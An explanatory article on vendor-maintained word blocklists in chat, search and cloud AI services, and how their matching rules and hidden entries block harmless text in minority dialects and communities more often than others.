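# Hidden vendor blocklists and their unequal effects on dialects and communities

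## What is a vendor-maintained blocklist?

A *blocklist* is a list of words, phrases or patterns used to block, remove or flag any text that contains them. Chat services, search engines, school web filters, advertising systems and AI products all use blocklists, mostly to shield users from obscenity and abuse. Many organisations don't write their own list but buy or download a product that includes one. Such a list is called a vendor-maintained blocklist because the company behind the product decides which entries it contains and when they change. Often neither the organisation nor its users can read the entries.

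A word filter can wrongly block a harmless text, which is a *false positive*, or let a harmful one through, which is a *false negative*. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless texts that the filter blocks, and it can differ a good deal between groups of people. A word that one list-maker treats as offensive may be an everyday word in a minority dialect, or the plain name of a body part in a leaflet on cancer screening. People who need such words have harmless texts blocked more often than others do. A *disparate effect* is a higher false positive rate for one group's language than for another's, whether or not anyone intended it.

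### The list, the matching rule and the action

A word filter has three parts: a list of entries, a matching rule that determines what counts as finding an entry in a text, and an action the system takes after a match. People who complain about "the blocklist" may mean any of these, and changing one can alter the results as much as changing another.

Discord, a chat service on which people run their own communities, offers a filter called AutoMod that separates each keyword from the rule for matching it. Discord's developer documentation, *Auto Moderation*, lists four ways to match a keyword: as a whole word, at the start of a word, at the end of a word, or anywhere in the text. If an administrator enters "cat" as a whole word, the filter catches "cat" but not longer words. Matching the start of a word also catches "cat-sitter", and matching the end also catches "bobcat". An entry "ana" that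 can match anywhere catches "bananas".

Other matching rules depend on the number of matches. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing web text for AI training, describes three word lists for checking web addresses. An entry from the first list must stand as a separate unit between hyphens or dots. An entry from the second triggers rejection wherever its letters occur, and the third list requires two matches in the same address. In *From Data to Device*, Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) used the proportion of listed words in a text. They were building a German language model and wanted to keep documents that contained only an isolated swear word, so they removed a text only if more than 0.5% of its words were on the list. This rule protects long texts much better than short ones, because a page of 1,000 words can contain five listed words and be kept, while a page of fewer than 200 words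 is removed for a single match.

The actions range from mild to severe:

- *Refuse.* AutoMod can stop a message before it appears. Under rules that administrators write themselves, it can also bar the sender from posting for a while.
- *Mask.* *Profanity filter, based on Shutterstock dictionary*, a free package for programmers, replaces the offending word with asterisks and leaves the rest of the sentence alone.
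- *Delete.* A company that collects web pages can drop every page on which a listed word occurs.
- *Flag.* Sightengine's *Toxic keyword lists and filters in 2025, the definitive guide* (2025) describes the simplest use of a list as marking a text for further review. Sightengine sells moderation software.
- *Deny revenue.* *Customized video filtering on YouTube* (2019) presents a list of more than 400 words and phrases for companies that do not want their advertisements on videos containing them. The video can stay online and still lose the income.

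The harm from a false positive depends heavily on what the program does with the matched text. A reader can usually guess a masked word, and a human reviewer can clear a flagged message, but if a program silently drops a page from a collection of millions, nobody is likely to restore it.

Two other tools appear alongside word lists in much of the evidence. A *classifier* is a trained model that scores a whole text for a category such as hate, so the same word may pass in one sentence and fail in another. A list of blocked web addresses bars a page or an entire site based on its address, regardless of its wording.

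Vendors often run these tools together, and they have practical reasons to keep the word list. *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation* (Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues, 2020) describes those reasons from inside Microsoft, which runs the search engine Bing. If a user reports an offensive search suggestion, a moderator can suppress it at once by adding it to a list, and it stays blocked even if a later version of the classifier would allow it. The paper also describes a weakness, which is that a list does not generalise and an entry works "in any circumstance". Its example is "scum", which is an insult after a person's name but an ordinary noun in a question about pond scum.

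### The parties

The *vendor* is the company that writes and updates the list and supplies it inside a product. The *deployer* is the business, school or developer that uses the product to serve its own *users*. On Discord, the vendor is Discord, which supplies ready-made lists of insults and slurs, sexual content, and severe profanity. The deployers are the administrators who switch those lists on for their communities, and the users are the members who chat there. Administrators can exempt words from the ready-made lists and write additional lists of up to 1,000 terms each. Discord promises to refine the ready-made lists over time, so a community's filter can change even if nobody in the community edits it.

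In that example, the filter blocks the words of someone who uses the product, but often it blocks a third party's words. When a school filter blocks a page, the pupil is the user, and the person who wrote the page has no dealings with the school or the vendor and will probably never hear of the block.

A single entry in an address list can affect many third parties. The best-known public example is the UT1 blocklist, a set of address lists sorted by theme. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), schools commonly use it to control internet access, and its maintainer, Fabrice Prigent, updates it two or three times a week. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes an address list of about 4.6 million entries, originally meant for universities, which AI developers reused to clean web text. The developers tried it on 832 million pages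 and then inspected by hand every address that had matched more than 4,000 times. They found fewer than 100 harmless sites, including pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms, but these accounted for a significant portion of everything the list removed. Each mistaken entry for a blogging platform affected everyone who kept a blog there. Because the developers inspected only addresses with many matches, a small site listed by mistake would have stayed on the list.

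### Who can read the list

Some lists are fully public. A programmer who installs the masking package described above can print all its entries with one command and remove a word with another. Anyone who thinks the filter masked a word by mistake can check whether it is on the list.

Other lists are visible only to the deployer. For example, Discord administrators write keyword lists for their own communities, and only people with permission to manage the community can view them. Other members have to ask what is on the list, but someone in the community can tell them.

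Discord's ready-made lists are harder to inspect. The company says it "will not publicize" the words on them because people with malicious intent could use the entries to get around the filter. Administrators learn that a word is on a list only when somebody in their community uses it. Discord's *Meet Your Newest Community Moderator* shows that the sender then gets a notice, and that moderators who have asked for alerts see the message in a channel of their choice, with the name of the rule it broke. They can exempt the word if they think the block was wrong. A community that blocks messages without asking for alerts depends on complaints from its members to find out which words are blocked.

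Nobody outside the vendor can read the most hidden lists, and their matches leave no clear trace. Hazen and colleagues write that search engines have mostly hidden how they suppress suggestions, again to avoid helping people who want to get around the controls. In 2020 neither Google nor Bing offered any completions for "jews are", "muslims are" or "catholics are". An outsider could see that the suggestions were missing, but not why. The cause could have been a list entry, a classifier, or a rule that turns off all suggestions for a phrase once several of them look offensive.

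An *opaque list* here is one whose entries neither the deployer nor the users can read. Discord's ready-made lists and the search engines' hidden lists are both opaque, although a Discord list reveals an entry each time it matches, while a search engine's list may reveal nothing.

### A public list and its reuse

Most of what researchers know about the effects of word lists comes from lists they can read, and one of these comes up repeatedly. Engineers at Shutterstock, a stock image company, compiled it for their own website. The site had millions of images and billions of user-submitted keywords, and the company wanted to keep obscene words out of its suggestions to customers. Shutterstock put the list online as *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it with credit. In a lighthearted accompanying note, the company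 invites readers to add words or use the list in their next game of Scrabble. The 28 language versions include Esperanto and Klingon.

In the note, the engineers also call their choice of entries subjective. They asked themselves, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They say the answer varies by culture, language and place, so they just have to make their "best guess".

That is a sensible test for autocomplete, but it doesn't test whether a text is harmful. A company that suggests text is offering something the customer did not ask for. It can be cautious, because a customer who wanted a missing word can type it with a few more keystrokes. Hazen and colleagues, for example, consider it potentially problematic for a search engine to complete "what does the" with "bible say about abortion", since nothing the user had typed suggested such a sensitive subject. But there is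 nothing wrong with a person typing that question, or with a page that answers it.

Sightengine counts 403 entries in the English list and finds that most of them concern sex and almost none concern hate speech. One entry is "barely legal", a phrase that Sightengine would not necessarily want to flag. An image library has good reason to worry about sexual suggestions in particular, but the same list would do very little to protect another service's users from racist abuse.

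Others adopted it anyway, for many purposes. Programmers built it into tools that keep obscenities out of polls and surveys, and into one that checks edits to place names on OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-made world map. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports moderators, includes it among word lists that a service might use to restrict usernames or to send posts to a human reviewer. IFTAS warns that such filtering can catch innocent words that contain a listed string and slurs that the insulted group has reclaimed. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) used its entries as search terms to find harmful material in AI training data.

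The reuse with the widest consequences came from Google. Its engineers applied the English list to the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of web text for training language models, and dropped every page that contained a listed word, as *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes. Orr's *9 Ways To See A Dataset* draws on a July 2022 interview with one of C4's creators, who called the filtering "the best bad option" available. None of the nine engineers on the team was responsible for looking after the dataset. They were reluctant to impose their own idea of good web content, and Google would not have let them release their own exclusion list. Using a public list solved both problems and let them leave the definition of acceptable content to whoever had written it.

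Shutterstock's engineers had decided what an image library should avoid suggesting. Google's team used their list to filter web content, although nobody had defined what web content was acceptable. Because the list was public, people could discover this mismatch, but publication did not prevent it.

Word lists also incorporate entries from one another, which makes their origins hard to trace. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) combined Shutterstock's 403 entries with a 958-word list described as the full set banned by Google. The combined list had only 965 words, so the longer list must already have included all but about seven of Shutterstock's. The most likely explanation is that entries were copied from one list to the other, despite the longer list's attribution to Google.

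*LDNOOBW V2* is an independent successor that merges many such collections and is named after the original's initials. It has 12,996 English entries, about 32 times as many as Shutterstock's list. Its compiler started it because Shutterstock's list "is not maintained anymore", and put 51 doubtful words in a separate file, with categories that include medical terms, religion and sexual orientation. Gold and colleagues were still using Shutterstock's list, in German and English, in July 2026.

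## What do today's AI products show of the lists they use?

Anyone can read the list that Shutterstock's engineers wrote, but the vendors of the largest cloud AI services keep their lists private. In these services, a language model runs on the vendor's computers. The deployer's program sends the model a text, called the *prompt*, and receives a *response*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can each check prompts and responses against a word list. None of them documents a way to read that list, but they differ in how much control they give the deployer and in what they send back when a word matches.

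### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out language models through a service called Bedrock. A deployer can place a *guardrail*, a bundle of filters, between its users and the model. The deployer can write its own list of words to filter. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, this list can hold up to 10,000 entries of at most three words each, and the deployer can search, edit and delete them. The deployer can also switch on a profanity list that AWS maintains. AWS describes that list in a single sentence, as based on "conventional definitions of profanity" and "continually updated", without specifying whose conventions it means.

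A deployer cannot take a word off the AWS list. AWS's technical reference page *GuardrailManagedWordsConfig* lists settings for whether to check prompts, whether to check responses, and whether a match in either should block the text or only produce a report, but none for exempting a word. AWS's *GuardrailManagedWords* describes the words as "pre-defined and managed by guardrails only" and says profanity is the only ready-made list for now. Redpanda's *Guardrail Policy Reference*, which covers a product built on Bedrock's filters, names no other ready-made list.

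In *Creating AI Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock, Part 2*, a set-up guide for administrators, Posey (2025) objects that the profanity list can only be switched on or off. Some words are offensive in American English but harmless in British English, and vice versa. A company that wants to allow one of these words has to switch off the whole list and write a replacement without a copy of the original. The same guardrail's classifiers for hate, insults and violence have strength settings, which Posey advises starting low and raising after testing.

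AWS discloses more once a word has matched. Its report on each match has a required field for the matched term, according to AWS's *GuardrailManagedWord* reference, so a deployer investigating a complaint can see which word caused it.

That field also allows a workaround. A deployer can set the profanity list to report matches without blocking them, then use its own program to decide which of the reported words to block. A British company could let through the words that its customers use innocently, but it would need a programmer, and it would learn which words were on the list only as they appeared in messages. For most of Bedrock's filters, a deployer can request a fuller report that includes checks with no match, but that option does not cover word filters, according to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026).

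The same guide explains how to run a guardrail on any text without calling a model. A clinic could run all its leaflets through the filter before opening a chatbot to patients, and see which words it flags. Because AWS keeps updating the list, the clinic would have to repeat the test from time to time.

### Google Gemini

Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes classifiers on Gemini models for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Deployers can set a threshold for each, and these classifiers have been off by default since Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google also runs filters for child sexual abuse material and personal information, which deployers cannot configure.

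The guide does not mention a word list, and its tables of reasons for blocking leave out the code "BLOCKLIST". A deployer has to find that code in the technical reference, Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API*, last updated in April 2026. It is listed there as one reason a model stopped writing, and the explanation is that the content contains "forbidden terms". A code of the same name for blocked prompts refers to a "terminology blocklist". A deployer who relied on the guide could therefore first learn of the list when it stopped a response.

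Developers who complained about Gemini's blocklist in 2024 could not switch it off. TomToms55 (2024) opened a discussion titled *HARM_CATEGORY_CIVIC_INTEGRITY* on the site where Google publishes code for Gemini developers. MarkDaoust, a collaborator on that project, replied that there were two sets of safety checks and that developers control only one of them. He gave BLOCKLIST as an example of the other.

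One affected developer was using Gemini 1.5 Pro to transcribe legal documents on sensitive subjects. In a forum thread titled *finishReason `BLOCKLIST`?*, they said they had already turned off all the available safety settings. They asked how to turn off the list too, whether Gemini could mask a forbidden term and carry on, and whether they could read the list anywhere. The reply suggested telling the model to censor offensive language itself. That might well prevent the blocks, but it would also change the transcript, and exact words can matter in legal documents. Nobody answered the question about where to read the list.

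Another developer asked Gemini to translate into Filipino a plan for teaching Spanish to children aged five to seven. The response, reproduced in the thread *Wrongfully blocked and flagged text as PROHIBITED_CONTENT and BLOCKLIST*, contained the code and two counts of the text's length, but no translation. The developer then tried the same text in Google AI Studio, a website for experimenting with the models. This time the translation began to appear, but it stopped partway through the names of colours, after "morado" (purple). A notice said "Content not permitted" and offered a link for editing the safety settings, all of which the developer had already set to block nothing.

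Someone else on the forum suspected the colour after "blanco", which is "negro", the Spanish for black. The guess is plausible, because a developer in TomToms55's thread on Google's code site reported that Gemini was blocking every prompt containing that word, even in the place name Río Negro. But the output had stopped three colours before "negro", and the code did not identify any word.

These complaints are about Gemini 1.5, which is now several generations old. Google may have since removed the word or changed how it matches words, but deployers have no list to check.

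### Microsoft Azure

In Foundry, Microsoft's Azure service for building with AI models, deployers can write and edit their own blocklists. They can also use a prebuilt one named "Profanity blocklist (English)", but Microsoft gives no instructions for viewing its terms or removing individual ones. In practice, deployers can use either the whole list or none of it, as with Amazon's.

Not every Microsoft moderation product includes the list. Sadiq (2025) asked whether Azure AI Content Safety, a separate service, had a default list for blocking "obvious bad words", and a moderator on Microsoft's forum answered that it did not.

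Microsoft returns less information than Amazon does after a match. In Microsoft's sample response, the profanity entry gives two true-or-false values, one for whether the filter found profanity ("detected") and one for whether it blocked the text ("filtered"), but not the word that matched.

For a deployer's own list, Microsoft's example gives the name of the list that matched, but again not the term. This is only a nuisance, because the deployer can open the list and compare it with the message, which isn't possible with the profanity list. The accompanying error text, "Please modify your prompt and retry", does little to help someone who doesn't know which word to change.

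A real response posted on *content filter*, a page of Microsoft's developer forum, follows the same pattern. A developer found that the models did not detect a Cantonese term for wrist-cutting and wrote a one-entry list to catch it. When this list blocked a prompt, the response included the list's name, "ChineseBlockList", and separately recorded that the profanity filter had found nothing, so the developer could tell which of the two lists had matched.

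Another developer on the page was running long research tasks that sometimes stopped with the reason "content_filter". The developer could not tell whether the prompt or the model's output had triggered the filter. The cause may have been a classifier rather than a blocklist, since both produce the same code.

### Products with a vendor's list inside

Many businesses buy a finished chatbot without setting up a cloud service themselves, so the chatbot company stands between them and whoever maintains the list. Ingenious AI, which sells chatbot software, says on its *Profanity* help page that customers can block messages containing profanity, flag them, or switch the filter off, but that the list itself "can't be customised and may be updated without notice".

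If customers want to be certain that the filter catches a particular word, the company advises them to add it to a list of their own. According to its help page on *Denied words*, customers can search and download this second list, which holds up to 10,000 entries. They can also predict what an entry will match. For example, "crypto" matches "CRYPTO" and "crypto!" but not "cryptography". Customers can therefore add words for the chatbot to block, but the only way to unblock a word that the profanity filter catches is to give up the whole filter.

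Neither help page identifies who writes the profanity list. It may be Amazon's Bedrock list, since the limit of 10,000 entries and the choice between blocking and detecting are the same, but this is a guess. If it is right, Ingenious AI cannot edit the list either, so it could not remove an entry that a customer complained about. Updates without notice can also cause a customer's chatbot to refuse a question it answered the week before, although nobody at the business has changed its settings.

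Discord's ready-made lists are secret too, but administrators can exempt words from them, up to 1,000 entries according to Discord's developer documentation. Moderators can also press a button to report alerts for harmless words, and Discord says it uses these reports to refine the lists. A vendor can therefore allow exceptions to a list without publishing it, so keeping its list private does not require Amazon to refuse them.

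Discord's arrangement has its own weaknesses. The ready-made lists cover only English, and Discord applies the same response to all three, so a community cannot use them to block slurs but only receive alerts about swearing. Discord's filters also always exempt people who have permission to manage the community, so the administrators who could add an exception never have their own messages blocked.

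### The path of one blocked message

Even when a vendor returns the matched word, the person who typed it may never see it. Suppose a British shop runs a customer-service chatbot on Bedrock with the profanity list switched on. If a customer types an everyday British word that is rude in the United States, and that word is on AWS's list, the customer may never find out which word was matched.

AWS has the full list. It sends back the matched word, the label "PROFANITY" and a refusal that the shop wrote in advance. The shop's developers could learn from this which word triggered the refusal, but not why AWS listed it or what else is on the list.

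But the shop's chatbot may not communicate with AWS directly. Large organisations often route such traffic through a *gateway*, a program that applies the same rules to messages from many applications. MuleSoft sells one that works with Bedrock. MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy* lists three labels that the gateway returns with an error when a guardrail blocks a prompt. They show that the guardrail rejected the text, whether the text was a prompt or a response, and which type of filter rejected it. For a word match, the type is "word_filter", whether the word was on AWS's profanity list or the shop's own. The labels therefore don't show which list contained the word, and they don't include the word itself. A developer at the shop could recover the word by running the customer's message through AWS again, if the shop had kept the message.

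The customer sees only what the chatbot displays. UnifyApps, which sells software for building AI agents, gives an example in which the agent responds to a listed word with "I am not allowed to answer this query" and invites the user to ask something else. This gives the customer no reason to suspect a word list. They may well conclude that the shop refuses to discuss their problem, or they may rephrase the question with the same word and get the same answer.

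Until September 2025, the code editor Zed gave users no feedback when Gemini blocked a prompt, as Bowers explained in *language_models* when fixing the fault. The fix added an error message and merged all of Google's reasons for blocking a prompt, including BLOCKLIST, into a single refusal category.

In the Bedrock example, MuleSoft could pass the matched word to the shop, and the shop could show it to the customer with an address for complaints. This would repair most of the damage. A business that uses Gemini cannot do this, because the code it receives from Google does not include the word. A deployer on Azure could tell a customer only that the profanity filter had found something.

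The table compares what deployers can do with each vendor's ready-made list, and what they receive when it matches.

| Product | Read the list | Exempt a word | Switch the list off | Information after a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | No documented way | No, unless the deployer programs its own exceptions | Yes | The matched word |
| Google Gemini | No documented way | No documented way | No, according to a project collaborator in 2024 | The code "BLOCKLIST" |
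| Microsoft Foundry | No documented way | No documented way | Yes | True or false for profanity |
| Ingenious AI | No documented way | No | Yes | A flag for profanity |
| Discord AutoMod | No | Yes, up to 1,000 entries | Yes | The blocked message, if moderators have asked for alerts |

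## Why does matching words produce unequal errors?

A word filter looks for the same entries in every message, but its errors can still affect some groups more than others. If a town's name contains a rude word, the people who live there have to type it whenever a form asks for their address, while most other people never type it.

### Matching letters

The most cautious common rule is to match whole words. Discord requires whitespace on both sides of a whole-word keyword and ignores capitalization. A keyword can also be a phrase, which is narrower still. An entry for "barely legal" doesn't match "barely" or "legal" on its own. But the filter misses every form the list-maker did not write down, including deliberate misspellings. *Impact of Sentiment Detection to Recognize Toxic and Subversive Online Comments* (2018) gives the example of "kl urself", which gets past an entry for "kill yourself".

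This drawback is worse in some languages than in others. Turkish adds endings where English would use separate words, so "çiçek" (flower) becomes "çiçeklerim" (my flowers), as Sightengine points out. A Turkish list therefore needs either many more entries or a looser matching rule. Chinese usually has no spaces between words, so software has to work out where each word begins and ends before matching them. In Sightengine's example, a filter that matched single characters would flag a sentence meaning "creativity is important" because the word for creativity contains a character that can be sexual in other contexts.

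Substring matching, which finds an entry anywhere in the text, catches more disguised insults but also many harmless words. This is called the *Scunthorpe problem*, after a town in the north of England. In April 1996 Doug Blackie, who lived there, tried to register with AOL, then a large internet provider. The registration program rejected his details because the second to fifth letters of "Scunthorpe" spell an obscenity. According to RISKS Digest (1996), a newsletter on the risks of computing, Blackie talked to AOL's staff and found that he could register as a resident of "Sconthorpe". AOL announced that it would use this spelling for the town from then on. In the same issue, Rob Kling, a member of the committee behind the newsletter, objected that removing people's identities in the name of decency raised issues of "genuine decency".

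The problem persisted in May 2020, when Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* quoted a Guardian report about Twitter. Twitter's pornography filter had kept the name of Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser, out of the trending topics while he dominated the news. Misspellings such as "#cummnings" trended instead.

Some list-makers accept such losses knowingly. In *New npm package for bot-makers*, Kazemi (2013) released a word filter for Twitter bots, programs that post automatically. He chose substring matching because new compound insults appeared faster than he could list them, and he was "willing to lose a few words like 'homogenous' and 'Pakistan'". Most people rarely need "homogenous", but losing "Pakistan" especially affects Pakistanis and people with family there, who use the country's name often.

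This doesn't matter much for a bot, because it can post about something else. But IFTAS includes Kazemi's list among those a service might use to restrict usernames. A service that also adopted his matching rule would reject a name like "PakistanCricketFan".

The most flexible rule is a *pattern*, a formula that describes many strings at once, such as all the versions of a word with letters replaced by digits. A pattern can be narrow or broad. Stream, which sells moderation software, explains to customers how to make a pattern match only whole words, and leaves substring matching off by default.

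Other filters match words by sound. In 2008, a filter on the free wireless network in Whakatāne, New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's name because "wh" in Māori usually sounds like an English "f". The town then added its name to a list of exceptions. Adding exceptions is effective, but it fixes only one word at a time, and only after somebody notices the problem.

### Matching without meaning

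A whole-word match shows only that a word is present. One of Sightengine's examples of an innocent match is "Dr. Pollock is booked all day." Most people rarely write that surname, but people named Pollock write it when they sign their emails, so a filter that matches the word would wrongly flag them more often.

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while a sentence about how many letters "bananas" has only mentions it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, apply this distinction to *counterspeech*, meaning replies that challenge hateful or false claims. One reply they cite explains that the charge "Jews are born greedy" comes from medieval stereotypes. Because it repeats the hateful sentence in full, any blocklist entry that catches the original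 also catches the reply. They compared 1,826 harmful statements with replies to them, and the longest run of words each pair shared averaged 3.44 words. That is longer than the longest entry a deployer can add to a word list on Amazon Bedrock. Quotation marks would help a filter tell use from mention, but people often leave them out in informal writing.

People also mention harmful words in news reports, lessons, court documents and accounts of their own lives. IFTAS asks moderators to compare calling someone a slur with writing that a stranger in the street called you one. A filter that only matches words treats both the same way. People who are often called slurs have more of these incidents to describe, so the filter is likely to block what they write more often.

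It is less clear how common such mentions are. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) checked whether mentions were inflating the toxicity scores of counterspeech. The researchers deleted quoted passages from the replies, replaced common slurs with "person", and rescored them. The overall results did not change, so mentions were probably rare in that material. Arguments with hate group members are a poor guide to how often people describe abuse they have suffered, but the result suggests that mentions may account for only a small part of what filters block.

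A word list can't detect tone either. Friends swear at each other affectionately, and members of an insulted group may use the insult among themselves to show solidarity, but the list matches these words just as it would in an attack.

### Choosing the entries

Lists of offensive words often don't show how their makers chose the words. *Revisiting Queer Minorities in Lexicons* (Ramesh, Kumar and KhudaBukhsh, 2022) compared twelve well-known English lists, ranging from 361 to 7,049 entries. Four came with no explanation of how the words were chosen, and experts had vetted only three. The researchers then compiled 115 words related to gender and sexual minorities, of which they judged 28 to be insulting and 87 not. No list contained more than 27 of the 115, and all twelve together contained 47.

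Because the lists agree so little, a group's treatment depends heavily on which one a vendor uses. Ramesh and colleagues point out that a list with slurs for gay men and lesbians but none for transgender people could leave transgender people less protected. A list that contains "gay" but not "lesbian" could block one group's everyday conversation but not the other's. Several of the lists include "gay" alongside slurs, which treats the name of a targeted group as if it were abuse.

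Kazemi said openly that he listed words he would not say himself, mostly racist, sexist and ableist ones. He also announced that the list would never include "shit", which many school filters would presumably block. Even people who face the same kind of abuse may need different lists. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025) studied abuse against disabled people on social media. One creator in the study turned on a ready-made filter on the streaming site Twitch and found that it removed words he did not consider offensive. Another had added "faker" to a filter to catch accusations of faking a disability. A general-purpose list is unlikely to include that word, and would block a lot of harmless text if it did.

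Lists tend to grow because list-makers hear much more about missed insults than about harmless messages blocked by mistake. Readers who see an insult complain, and someone adds an entry, but often only the sender knows that a harmless message was blocked. For *ModSandbox* (2022), Song, Lee and colleagues interviewed five volunteer Reddit moderators who write rules for a tool called AutoModerator. The moderators found out about wrongful removals if the person affected wrote to them or if they went through the tool's log, which one of them admitted to not doing very often. Two of the five also had trouble working out which part of a post had triggered which rule.

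ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, found the same problem when it interviewed 19 online content creators. One of them, who has more than 100,000 followers and covers gender identity, would look at the comments the filter had held back and find "people talking about normal stuff". This person didn't have the energy to approve them, so they stayed hidden. Twelve of the 19 wanted to see how many comments each blocklist entry had caught, which the major platforms did not show. ADL built a prototype that did. One participant was considering adding a swear word to her list, but changed her mind when the prototype showed her that it would have removed funny comments from a friend.

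Without that kind of feedback, people mostly add words to their lists. One creator's list had more than 100 phrases, including alternative spellings, and a participant in *Ignorance is Not Bliss* said she was "constantly updating" hers with new variations. Shagun Jhaver, one of the prototype's developers, says in Rutgers' *FilterBuddy tool is designed to protect minority content creators from online hate* that people on many platforms could not search the rules they had already set.

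Deleting an entry takes seconds, but a list-maker has little reason to do it. People will complain if the deletion lets a slur through, whereas a bad entry can block harmless messages for years without anyone objecting. This argument is based on incentives, not on data about deletions. If it is right, the bad entries most likely to survive are those that affect people who seldom complain or whose complaints get little attention.

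### How small differences add up

A small difference in how often people use listed words can become a large difference in how often a filter blocks them. Let *p* be the probability that any one word of a harmless text matches an entry. The probability that it doesn't match is 1 − *p*. If the words are independent of each other, the probability that none of the *n* words in the text matches is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A filter that blocks on a single match therefore blocks the text with probability

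1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table applies this to two groups, using illustrative figures. One word in 2,000 matches the blocklist in the first group's harmless texts (*p* = 0.0005), and one in 200 in the second's (*p* = 0.005).

| Length of text | First group blocked | Second group blocked | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 0.5% | 4.9% | 4.4 points | 9.8 |
| 100 words | 4.9% | 39.4% | 34.5 points | 8.1 |
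| 500 words | 22.1% | 91.8% | 69.7 points | 4.2 |

Because all these texts are harmless, the percentages are false positive rates. The last two columns give two measures of a disparate effect. The *difference* is the second group's false positive rate minus the first's, or how many more of every 100 harmless texts are blocked for the second group. The *ratio* is the second group's rate divided by the first's, or how many times as likely the second group's harmless texts are to be blocked. Here the difference grows with the length of the text while the ratio shrinks, so it is best to report both groups' rates, from which readers can work out either measure.

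A more lenient rule can also reduce the difference between the two groups' false positive rates while increasing their ratio. With Gold and colleagues' 0.5% threshold, for example, a filter blocks a 500-word text only if it finds at least three matches. Under that rule, the first group's rate falls from 22.1% to 0.2%, and the second's from 91.8% to about 46%. Both groups are much better off and the difference is smaller, but the ratio rises from about four to more than 200, because the rule removes nearly all the first group's false positives and only about half of the second's.

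In real texts, listed words cluster. A recipe for chicken breasts, for example, repeats the word "breast". Clustering lowers the blocking rates, because the same number of matches falls in fewer texts. The second group's 100-word texts contain half a match each on average. If every text with a match had five of them, only one text in ten would have any, and the filter would block 10% instead of 39.4%. The first group's rate would likewise fall from 4.9% to 1%, which is still only a tenth of the second group's rate.

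A single blocklist entry can cause a gap this large. If one everyday word accounts for nine-tenths of the second group's matches, deleting it brings that group's rate down to the first group's, but someone has to identify the word first.

### The share of blocks that are wrongful

The proportion of a filter's blocks that are mistakes depends partly on how much harmful text there is to catch, so the false positive rate alone doesn't show it. In a second illustration, two groups each send 10,000 messages, 1% of them harmful. The list correctly blocks 60% of the harmful messages, or 60 from each group. It also wrongly blocks 99 of the first group's 9,900 harmless messages, a false positive rate of 1%, and 495 of the second group's, a rate of 5%.

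So 62% of the first group's blocks are wrongful (99 out of 159), and 89% of the second's (495 out of 555). Even a 1% false positive rate can make most blocks wrongful when there are 99 harmless messages for every harmful one. If 10% of the messages were harmful, only 13% and 43% of the same list's blocks would be wrongful.

Gligorić and colleagues call the false positive rate the standard measure of such mistakes. *Accuracy*, the share of all messages that a filter judges correctly, is more familiar but a poor substitute. In the example with 1% harmful messages, the list is 98.6% accurate for the first group and 94.7% accurate for the second, but a filter that blocked nothing would be 99% accurate for both.

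A filter can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat them very differently, because accuracy gives a missed insult and a blocked harmless message the same weight. Suppose each group sends 1,000 harmful messages and 9,000 harmless ones. The filter misses 460 of the first group's harmful messages and blocks 90 of its harmless ones. For the second group, it misses 100 and blocks 450. It makes 550 mistakes in each group, so its accuracy is 94.5% for both, but the second group's harmless messages are five times as likely to be blocked.

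An average over all users can also hide the gap. If the second group sends only 5% of the harmless messages, false positive rates of 1% and 5% average to 1.2%, so a vendor that looks only at the average will see little sign of a problem.

All these measures depend on someone judging which messages are harmless. If the people who label the test messages regard a dialect's everyday words as abusive, wrongful blocks will count as correct and the results will not show the disparity.

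### What word lists do well

Lists remain popular because they are cheap, a programmer can set up a simple one very quickly, and they can stop a message before anyone reads it. Human moderators can't keep up with the volume. *Impact of Sentiment Detection to Recognize Toxic and Subversive Online Comments* reported in 2018 that Facebook had 20,000 moderators, while its automated systems flagged enough messages to occupy 180,000 moderators.

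Lists are also easy to understand. Song and colleagues write that moderators of small communities prefer tools like keyword filters because moderators can adapt them to local norms, predict their effects, and explain mistakes to the people affected. Reddit's AutoModerator removed about 103.6 million posts and comments in 2021, or 58.9% of everything moderators removed. Not all of these contained listed words, since the tool can also check other things, such as account age.

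Reddit has since developed an alternative called Rules Hub, which uses AI to judge whether a post goes against the intent of a community's rules. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) reported in August that more than 700 communities had tested it. Rules Hub is optional, and moderators choose whether it removes posts or only flags them.

Exact matches have practical uses that a classifier's scores lack. Sightengine notes that when a service knows which word matched, it can treat "stupid" more leniently than a severe slur. It also considers lists, combined with rules for altered spellings, the best tool for catching words disguised to get past a filter.

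Some of these advantages depend on being able to read the list. Several of ADL's interviewees distrusted automated tools based on trained models, such as Twitch's, whose workings they couldn't see. They liked the idea of ready-made word lists, but only from people who understood how their community talked. An opaque list is as fast and cheap as a visible one, but a deployer can't predict what it will block.

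## What do word lists do to text in minority dialects?

The most detailed measurements are of C4, the web corpus from which Google's engineers removed every page containing a word on Shutterstock's English list. Both the list and the original web text are public, so Dodge and colleagues could identify the removed pages and what they contained.

### Two copies of one corpus

C4 comes from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Google's engineers dropped lines that did not end in a punctuation mark, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be in English. They also used the word list to remove pages. Google published the code to recreate C4, but running it costs thousands of dollars, so Dodge and colleagues put two versions online for anyone to download, one with every filter applied and one with every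 filter except the word list. Comparing the two shows which pages the list removed.

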